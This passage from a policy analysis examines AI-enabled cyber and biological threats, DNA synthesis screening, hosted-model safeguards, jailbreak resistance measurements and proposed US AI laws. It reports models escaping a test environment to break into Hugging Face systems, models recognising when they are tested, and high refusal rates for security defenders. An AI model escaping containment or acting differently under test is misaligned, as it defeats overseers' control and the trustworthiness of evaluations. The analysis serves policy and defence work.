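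The United States has found this difficult. The EPA tried to require basic cybersecurity measures at water utilities during the Biden administration, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. Hammer cites EPA figures showing that more than 70% of the water systems inspected since September 2023 were breaking basic federal security requirements. The country has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small and without an IT department. A heavy fine would take money from the same budget that pays for repairs, so many of these utilities need grants or shared technical staff as well as rules. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reported growing support for both stricter oversight and more money after the July attacks.

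### Why defenders need the same capability

Defenders, like attackers, begin by looking for flaws. They often also have to show that an attacker could exploit a flaw, so that engineers fix it before less serious problems, and then check that the fix works. Developers can restrict who uses a model with these skills, but they cannot easily build one that is good at defence and useless for attack.

Over two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a test version of AISI's own research platform. They found and fixed several problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

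When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also announced Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI laboratories and other companies. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave its partners access so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. By Anthropic's own count, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Most of them still needed repair at the time of the announcement.

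A head start gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can find them. Suppose a new model can find 100 serious flaws in software that utilities use, and defenders can repair 20 a month. If defenders get the model three months before attackers get something equally good, they can repair 60 flaws, leaving 40 when the attackers start looking. If one country bans the model and a foreign developer later releases an equivalent to everyone, all 100 remain. A ban that every country obeyed would keep the model from attackers too.

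The head start is worth less where repairs are slow. A browser company can send a repair to millions of people in days, but a flaw in a 20-year-old pump controller may stay there until somebody replaces the controller. A model that finds flaws in such equipment may help attackers more than defenders, so the case for withholding it is stronger.

Neither the American bill nor ControlAI's British draft deals well with this problem, because both could punish people who build such a model for defence. Legislators could exempt supervised defensive work, but would have to decide who qualifies. Large software companies would probably get access first. A village waterworks would benefit mainly from the software fixes those companies release, if it has someone to install them.

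## Biological weapons: what AI adds and where they can be stopped

A person who attacks a water utility can do nearly all the work at a computer. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also has to obtain materials and succeed in a laboratory, so suppliers, colleagues and the police have chances to stop him that don't depend on which AI model he uses.

### From a plan to an outbreak

| Stage | What the attacker needs | What AI might add | Who might stop him |
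|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Scientific knowledge and judgement | Explanations, summaries of research, criticism of a plan | AI developers, police |
| Acquisition | Biological material and equipment | Less, because a model cannot hand over either | Suppliers, laboratories, customs officers |
| Production | Practical skill, time and somewhere to work | Advice when an experiment fails | Colleagues, laboratory managers, police |
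| Release | A way to expose people to an agent that is still dangerous | Advice that he cannot easily test | Police beforehand; health agencies can limit the harm afterwards |

Production depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which Aum Shinrikyo lacked and the man the FBI blames for the anthrax letters had built up over decades. A written procedure can tell a beginner to keep his cells healthy, but he has to learn from practice what healthy cells look like and what to do when they start dying. A model can help by answering questions about a failed experiment or commenting on a photograph of it.

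### Chatbots and biological design tools

Developers train chatbots such as Claude mainly on text, and biological design tools on DNA or protein sequences. A chatbot can explain established science to a novice. Scientists use design tools to predict what a sequence does or to propose new sequences. These tools mainly help experts, because a novice would hardly know what to ask them for or how to test their suggestions.

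A chatbot could therefore help more people make a known weapon, while a design tool could help a few skilled people make a novel one, meaning an agent that differs in some important way from anything in nature. Scientists develop most defences, such as vaccines, diagnostic tests and lists of dangerous sequences, for organisms they have already studied, so doctors facing a new disease might have none of these at first. The disease might also be more harmful than natural ones. However, a new design is more likely to fail than a known agent, and its makers cannot find out whether it works without experiments.

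In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The research could lead to treatments for infections that resist antibiotics. It also suggests that designers still have to do a lot of laboratory work, since about 19 in 20 designs failed.

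Laws aimed at the largest AI models may miss these tools. Evo 2, a large DNA model that the Arc Institute released with open weights in 2025, took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to train, about a fifth of the threshold for the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill's separate ban on models that "uplift" the design of biological weapons could cover a smaller tool, but a prosecutor would have to show that the tool could do this.

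### A laboratory trial with novices

The largest public trial of chatbots in a biology laboratory found no clear benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together imitated making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The virus they worked with was harmless. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their usual safety filters.

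The main outcome was success in all three central tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

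Other results are weak evidence of a modest benefit. The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

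The trial does not rule out that chatbots help. Hong and colleagues had expected 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group to complete the central tasks. So few did that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

The models also dated from mid-2025, and later ones may not share some of their faults. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises a later analysis of the participants' transcripts by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but they may do less to make up for a beginner's lack of manual skill. Users may also get better at using the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated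 YouTube as more useful than any single model.

The trial was also easier than a real project in other ways. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and they did not have to join the separate tasks into one continuous process. Even the nine who succeeded did not show that they could set up a laboratory and make a virus on their own.

AI helps novices much more when they work only at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and on three of those, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so these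 novices were not getting the most out of them.

Together, the two studies suggest that models give novices knowledge much more easily than laboratory skill. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models, so we don't know whether the gap has narrowed.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds to judge how dangerous a model is in chemistry and biology. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could develop a novel weapon with the model's help instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

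In its June 2026 system card (a safety report on a new model) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, though it was not fully confident that the model had them. It did the same with Claude Opus 5 in July, and its Transparency Hub lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 as another such model. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

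Anthropic's decision relied on several exercises with people. In one exercise, five teams planned a catastrophic attack on paper. Each team had a biologist, an operations specialist and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift from AI at most stages, with the least in acquisition and production. Every plan had critical gaps.

In another study, Anthropic used a legitimate problem to test whether AI could replace rare expertise. Six biologists, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists beat all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

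In September Anthropic ran a similar exercise with five teams for Claude Mythos 5.1. The specialists did slightly better this time, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. In a separate exercise, biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given one of the company's models a 4, the score for help comparable to that of a world-leading expert. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2 either.

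Mythos 5.1 also presented guesses as figures and made large errors of scale. Users who knew enough to challenge it tended to catch these errors, while others carried them into later work. If this is generally true, a model like this helps a competent team more than it helps a beginner.

The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises the process behind that conclusion. It objects that Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts and did not ask any outside organisation to check its biological assessment. It also suggests that one automated test may have given the model too few resources to do its best. In exercises with five or six teams, one unusually good team can change the result.

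A prosecutor could use a CB-1 decision as evidence, as with OpenAI's "Critical" label, so the threat of prison might make developers less willing to publish decisions they make partly out of caution.

### How synthesis screening works

Many biologists order DNA from companies that make it to the customer's design. An attacker who needs such DNA has to turn a plan on a computer into physical material, and the supplier can refuse to help. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace efforts to prevent misuse back to 2002, when scientists showed that they could build a virus from chemically made DNA. Companies were using screening software voluntarily by the mid-2000s. A typical check has four steps:

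1. The order. The customer submits a sequence and identifies himself.
2. The sequence check. Software compares the order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. A match does not prove danger, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives.
3. The customer check. The supplier confirms who the customer is and whether he has a legitimate use for the material. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason for an order that would be alarming from a private address.
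4. Escalation. Staff examine doubtful orders, ask the customer to explain, and can refuse the order or report it to the authorities.

Suppliers need the customer check because attackers are rare. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders, ten of them malicious, and their software flags 97% of the malicious orders and 1% of the innocent ones. It would flag about 10,000 orders, of which only about one in 1,000 would be malicious. If the customer check then cleared 99% of the innocent buyers, investigators would have about 110 orders to examine instead of 10,000.

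Human judgement also improves the sequence check, though it takes more work. Under 2010 American guidance, suppliers looked only at the closest match in a database. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes how members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a voluntary industry group, instead had a person assess the complete list of matches. Guidance from HHS (2023), the American health department, recommended expanding screening to every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, as knowledge and methods improve.

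### AI-designed sequences

Screening software looks for similarity to known dangers, so an AI-designed protein could escape notice if it did the same harm with an unfamiliar sequence. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). According to heise online's *Study*, they used open-source AI to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems, and thousands got through.

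The researchers then worked with suppliers to update the software. GlobalSpec, a trade publication, reports that the new versions caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second test. The variants were computer predictions, and it is unclear how many of the proteins would have worked, so the 3% that the software missed is not an estimate of how often a real attacker would succeed. *The Paraphrase Project*, a co-author's page about the study, presents the result as evidence that better software can recognise altered versions of known proteins.

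Wholly new proteins are harder to screen for, because a supplier can check a sequence against a list only if someone knows what belongs on it. In a comment that the Science Media Centre published with the study, an expert described predicting which future proteins would be dangerous as a "significant future challenge".

Anthropic also tests whether its models can design DNA that gets past screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the test's criteria for one of ten pathogens. The company plans to drop this test because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work in a laboratory.

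### American rules on synthetic DNA

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 screening framework with a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

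- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. New machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and a violation can count against the buyer's whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

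The policy's main gap is that it does not bind companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals that take no federal research grants. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private buyers may screen all orders, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy is also easier to change than a law, because a later president can revise it.

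Scientists have welcomed the policy but pointed out other weaknesses. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks it will make misuse harder but finds some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it applies only to new benchtop machines, although many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the older machines but does not require them to. Gronvall also warns that people can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts whether NIST will have enough money to do so much work so quickly.

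### The bill to cover every buyer

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 that would close the largest gap. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would require screening by anyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, whether or not the buyer has federal funding. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would review them at least every two years. It would also audit suppliers and send them test orders at random intervals.

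Under the bill, a court could impose civil penalties of up to $500,000 on an individual and $750,000 on a company, but no prison time. A supplier that failed an audit would get a grace period to correct the problem. This mix of inspection, help and penalties resembles the one that worked best in the research on corporate crime. The duty to check orders is also easier to enforce than the AI bills, because an inspector can test a supplier by placing an order, while prosecutors under the AI bills would have to prove what a researcher knew about a model's abilities.

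The bill has unusual support from the AI industry. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter calling for a screening law. Its signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. AI companies have an obvious interest in shifting some responsibility to DNA suppliers. But the manufacturers would have to do the screening, and a law would stop less careful rivals from undercutting them.

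By mid-November 2026, Congress had not passed this bill or a similar House bill, H.R. 10197. Both will lapse in January unless Congress acts first. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills, also cover American suppliers' sales to foreign customers, and pass the result early in the next Congress.

### Britain, the European Union and other suppliers

Britain published screening guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to check orders and customers but does not require them to. The European Commission has gone further by including screening in its proposed biotechnology law, according to the American advocacy group ARI (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree to the proposal before it becomes binding.

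Even so, Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies may adopt American standards so that they can sell to American customers. This incentive would not affect a supplier with no American business. A voluntary group such as the International Gene Synthesis Consortium also has no control over companies that choose not to join.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) describe what they think success would look like by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want policies and public disclosures to leave an attacker unsure which suppliers are careless. That uncertainty matters because a single report to the police could end his project. It would matter less to an attacker who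 could buy from a supplier his own government controls.

### Keeping hazardous data out of training

Developers can also make a biological design tool less dangerous by excluding some data from its training. These tools are trained to find patterns that connect a sequence with its effects, so they are usually worse at predicting the properties of organisms missing from their training data. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, other animals and plants. Excluding data is especially useful for open-weight models because it does not depend on a filter that users can remove.

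Leaving hazardous data out of a model's training is not a permanent safeguard, since somebody with the missing data and enough skill could train the model further. Much of the relevant data is already public, and nobody can withdraw it. Governments have a better chance of controlling new data, particularly from experiments that measure what makes a pathogen more dangerous. Some researchers have proposed grading biological data by risk, much as countries grade laboratories, so that most of it would stay open and only vetted scientists could use the most hazardous part.

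Vaccine developers are the most likely to suffer from these restrictions, because they study the same properties an attacker would want to understand. Vetted access would help them if it were quick. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), treats biological data as a separate part of a prevention strategy, alongside AI tools and synthesis screening. A legislature that only punished AI developers would leave control of that data to the scientists, journals and funders who produce and publish it.

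### Detection, vaccines and protective equipment

If prevention fails, the harm depends on how soon health agencies notice an outbreak and what they can do about it. If infections double every week, an outbreak of 1,000 infections that goes unnoticed for four more weeks will grow to 16,000. Laboratories can look for unusual genetic material in hospital samples and sewage, which may reveal a disease before doctors recognise it.

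AI may improve these systems. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the start-up Radical Numerics claims its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. This could be especially useful to American border officers, who can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. But a company's description of its own product is weak evidence, and users would soon stop trusting a detector that raised many false alarms.

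Vaccines take longer. Regulators first authorised a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, wants to shorten this to 100 days for a new threat. Even 100 days is a long time when a disease spreads quickly, and manufacturers would then have to produce enough doses.

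Protective equipment can protect people during some of that time because it does not have to match a particular disease. Good respirators, ventilation and air filters reduce exposure to many airborne agents, including new ones. If each infected person infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new infections in the tenth round. If these measures prevented 70% of transmission, each infected person would infect 0.9 others on average and the outbreak would shrink. A 70% reduction would be hard to achieve and would require people to use the equipment properly, but smaller reductions still slow the disease and give hospitals more time. For an agent that does not spread between people, early diagnosis and stocks of treatments matter more.

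Gronvall also argues for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparation because these defences would help in any future pandemic, whether it began naturally or with an attack. A ban on AI models would not help in a natural pandemic.

### What would stop a state

The table compares these controls for three kinds of attacker. Its entries are broad judgements, and a poor state with few specialists may be closer to the middle column.

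| Control | Novice | Skilled group | State with its own laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer chatbots | Can remove important help | Causes some delay | Little effect |
| Synthesis screening | Can stop acquisition | Can stop it or force a riskier route | Little effect |
| Data restrictions | Little effect, since he cannot use design tools well | May prevent some novel designs | Some delay, until it produces its own data |
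| Detection, vaccines and protective equipment | Limit the harm | Limit the harm | Limit the harm |

A state can make its own DNA, run its own experiments and order its scientists to ignore foreign rules. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would also have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but it does not believe states are currently prioritizing this.

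Detection, vaccines and protective equipment work no matter who made the weapon. They also reduce what a state could gain by using one, which is the idea behind Sherwood-Randall and colleagues' title. But they do not prevent a state from developing a weapon in secret, and a government that could protect its own soldiers in advance might still find one useful. Using it would be riskier if enemies could quickly trace the outbreak to that government. The United States has become better at tracing biological attacks since the anthrax letters, but the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warns that the country is still not fully ready to determine who was responsible for the next one.

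## Controls on the release and use of hosted models

The developer of a hosted model can see attackers' questions while they are still planning, whereas a DNA supplier sees only the order and a water company sees an attack only when it reaches its network. The developer therefore has several chances to stop them, though each safeguard misses some attackers and inconveniences some honest users.

### One request, six safeguards

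Someone who wants a hosted model's help to break into a water company's controllers starts by opening an account. The developer can check the person's identity, location and payment details, and refuse people it has banned before or who live where it offers no service. These checks are usually light for ordinary accounts, and the users in China whom OpenAI banned in 2026 had got past them by hiding their location. Stricter checks would stop more attackers, but would also exclude honest people who have no suitable documents or don't want an AI company to keep copies of them.

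A model may refuse a would-be attacker's question because its developer has trained it to decline such requests. OpenAI tests this training with its other safeguards switched off, using conversations that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model that July, avoided a forbidden answer in 93.4% of the conversations about violent wrongdoing. The older GPT-5.1 did so in 95.5%, so newer models are not always better at this. Trained refusal works best on openly criminal requests and less well when someone lies about his purpose, as the GTG-1002 hackers did. It also frustrates security staff who ask the same question for a good reason.

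After a model starts to answer, a classifier (a separate program that checks for dangerous content) can still stop it partway through. In GPT-5.6 Sol, classifiers do this by monitoring the model's internal activity as it writes. A summary of the system card by the security company NeuralTrust also describes a two-stage check, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about computer security or biology and a slower model then checks whether the answer breaks the rules. Classifiers can miss a request that looks harmless by itself, and they block some legitimate ones. OpenAI lets users resend a blocked request to a less capable model, which may be good enough for a student but not for someone investigating a serious break-in.

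Developers can monitor accounts for patterns across many conversations, which is how Anthropic noticed the GTG-1002 campaign. But a user may finish a short task before anyone looks, and a developer can't see what the same user asks another company's model. Monitoring also reduces honest users' privacy, because the developer has to keep records of their conversations and sometimes have an employee read them.

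A developer that is suspicious enough of a user can close his account. He may open another, as the operator of the covert platform for life scientists did within days of Anthropic's ban. A mistaken ban can cut a business off from a service it depends on. The developer can also report the user to the police, who can arrest him. Reporting works only if somebody recognises how serious the threat is, which OpenAI did not do before the British Columbia shooting.

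Using both a model's trained refusals and a classifier lets through far fewer dangerous requests than using either alone, provided that the two fail independently. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each would miss 10% of dangerous requests on its own. If their failures are independent, only 1% of requests get past both. If the same requests tend to get past both, the figure is closer to 10%.

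An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100). If the developer closes the attacker's account after ten suspicious attempts, that chance falls to about 10%. Each new account gives the attacker ten more attempts, so a good identity check makes the ban more effective.

### How much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards

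Experts have defeated the safeguards of every system that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has examined, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time they need is a more useful measure. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, finds that the later of two models released six months apart took about 40 times as much expert effort to defeat. Xander Davies leads AISI's red team, which attacks systems to find their faults. In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described an increase in the time needed from ten minutes to seven hours.

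The protection was uneven. Davies's team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. These figures come from different models and kinds of request, so they do not show a trend, but they suggest that developers can protect against hacking about as well as against biological misuse if they make the effort.

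Six hours of an expert's time is a serious obstacle for an angry teenager but a small one for a spy agency. The figure may understate the difficulty for a criminal, because AISI works with the developers and its staff have no reason to fear arrest. It can also overstate the protection, because an expert who finds a weakness can tell other people, who can then exploit it in far less time until the developer repairs it.

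Davies also found that more capable models were not much better protected. Differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097), and he attributes improvements in resistance to engineering investment. This is good evidence for putting legal pressure on developers, because if safeguards improve when companies spend money on them, a penalty that makes companies spend more could raise *r*, the extra share of attacks that developers block.

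Safeguards can also get worse. In November 2026, OpenAI documented GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It had found in testing that the models' resistance had declined, so it adjusted what they would refuse. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits the company with reporting this plainly but says the change only partly solved the problem. A regulator therefore can't assume that a new model is as well protected as the last one. Outside testers also help. AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities when it examined biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic.

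The burden the safeguards place on honest users is harder to measure. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. Some of that activity was probably innocent, and the figure doesn't measure how much harmful activity still gets through. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates at all the leading companies.

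### Separate access for vetted users

Defenders and attackers often send a model the same request, and no classifier can distinguish between the two groups by the wording alone. Under tiered access, the developer withholds some capabilities from the public but provides them to users it has vetted.

Daybreak, OpenAI's computer security programme, has two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders, who need to find and repair flaws or respond to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for teams that do advanced research or attack networks, with permission, to test them.

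OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out requests for advanced hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% for Blue users, for whom OpenAI removes the filters outside the model, so nearly all the refusals came from the model's own training. We can't count all these refusals as mistakes, because many of the requests would be dangerous if they came from a stranger. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work and offers only to Red users, completed 95.0%.

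Access also depends on the model. The table gives the main rules from OpenAI's help pages in late November 2026.

| Model | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Usually standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
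| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

OpenAI was more cautious when it first released Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026) reported on 1 September that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber features. The group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. By late November any organisation with Red approval could use Astra with fewer refusals. A developer can widen access in steps like this and stop if it sees misuse.

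Some defenders think the limits are still too tight. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that researchers with Blue access feel at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models without safeguards. Their complaint is strongest where the attacker's model is nearly as good as the one defenders can use.

Anthropic offers its Fable models to the public and reserves its Mythos models for vetted users. Representative Ted Lieu said that the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers to restrict access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities, according to his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). If he is right, officials can already influence who uses a hosted model without a new law. Tiered access also exists in biology,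 where OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for a model made for life scientists.

### Who does the vetting

OpenAI vets Daybreak's applicants itself. It may ask an organisation about its security work, its planned use of the models and how to verify its identity. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. OpenAI says that a contract or purchase alone doesn't guarantee access. Approved users can't resell their access or use it on systems they don't have permission to test.

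OpenAI has a conflict of interest, because sales to defenders are an important source of revenue and every rejection loses a customer. It also lacks the powers of a government. It can ask who owns a company, but it can't search an intelligence agency's files or compel a foreign bank to answer.

A front company might pass review because most of what it tells the reviewer is true. It could be registered, employ real engineers and do real security work while its owner reports to a foreign intelligence service. Many honest security firms are also small and secretive about their clients, so a reviewer can't infer much from those traits. An approved company could unknowingly employ an attacker, since North Koreans have used invented identities to get remote jobs.

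Tiered access makes most attackers worse off, but it can make a successful impostor much better off. If 20 front companies apply and the developer correctly rejects 95% of them, one still gets a model that does what the public version refuses to do. The developer therefore has to keep monitoring customers after approving them. Since September, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts, which makes those accounts harder to steal. The Vanguard USA reports that GPT-6 Cyber also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

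Governments could help by checking applicants' ownership and known links to foreign agencies. But if officials made every decision, small utilities might wait months for approval, and a government could deny access to organisations it dislikes. A sensible compromise would be to let the developer decide most cases and have the government check applicants for the most dangerous tier.

### Making developers use these controls

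Most of these safeguards are voluntary. In its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient, and it can rewrite the framework.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that breaks it may face public pressure, but a careless developer can decline to sign.

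Three proposals would create legal duties. Senator Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025, and Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a discussion draft that names Representatives Obernolte and Trahan as sponsors.

| Proposal | Main duty | Penalty |
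|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Take part in Energy Department testing before release | Fine of at least $1 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Be able to restrict or shut down a model, and do so when Homeland Security orders it | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for ignoring an emergency shutdown order |
| Great American AI Act draft | Publish a safety framework, report incidents and have an audit twice a year | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

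Hawley's bill would give government testers the most access. They could ask for a model's code, training data and weights, and would have to try to defeat its safeguards as skilfully as a sophisticated attacker would. But the bill only requires developers to take part in the tests, so a company whose model did badly could still release it unless Congress passed another law to prevent that. OpenAI also found, according to Zvi, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when somebody was testing it, so a good result might not predict how a model behaves with real users.

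The Kill Switch Act's sponsors were mainly concerned about loss of control. They introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The bill would also help against misuse, because it requires developers to be able to suspend accounts and risky uses as well as whole systems. The government could order a limited restriction where that was enough, rather than a complete shutdown that would also cut off hospitals and defenders. However, an order can't take back advice that an attacker has already received. The bill also leaves out smaller developers, since it generally covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power.

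Regular audits are the main advantage of the Great American AI Act draft. Licensed auditors would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would judge whether the company followed its own rules and whether its safeguards were adequate. Developers would have to report a safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Safety incidents would include the theft of model weights and the failure of a model's safeguards.

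The draft has a large gap in its protection of infrastructure because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack by a model only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". Like Illinois SB 3444, the draft would therefore probably exclude an attack directed by a gang. The definition fits biological weapons better because it covers a model that gives somebody help that isn't publicly available.

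The auditors' independence is another weakness. Each developer would choose its own auditor and presumably pay it, although the government would set rules on conflicts of interest and could revoke an auditor's licence. Victims of a disaster could sue the auditor only for wilful misconduct. The audit and disclosure rules would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. The draft would meanwhile stop states from specifically regulating AI model development, which could displace parts of laws such as California's SB 53.

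The effect of a daily fine also depends on a company's revenue. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day is a serious threat. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so the same fine would take less than 1% of its revenue. Even the $20 million penalty for ignoring a shutdown order would take about 15% of a day's revenue. Regulators need a stronger sanction for a rich company that thinks a fine is worth paying.

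### Punishing deception instead

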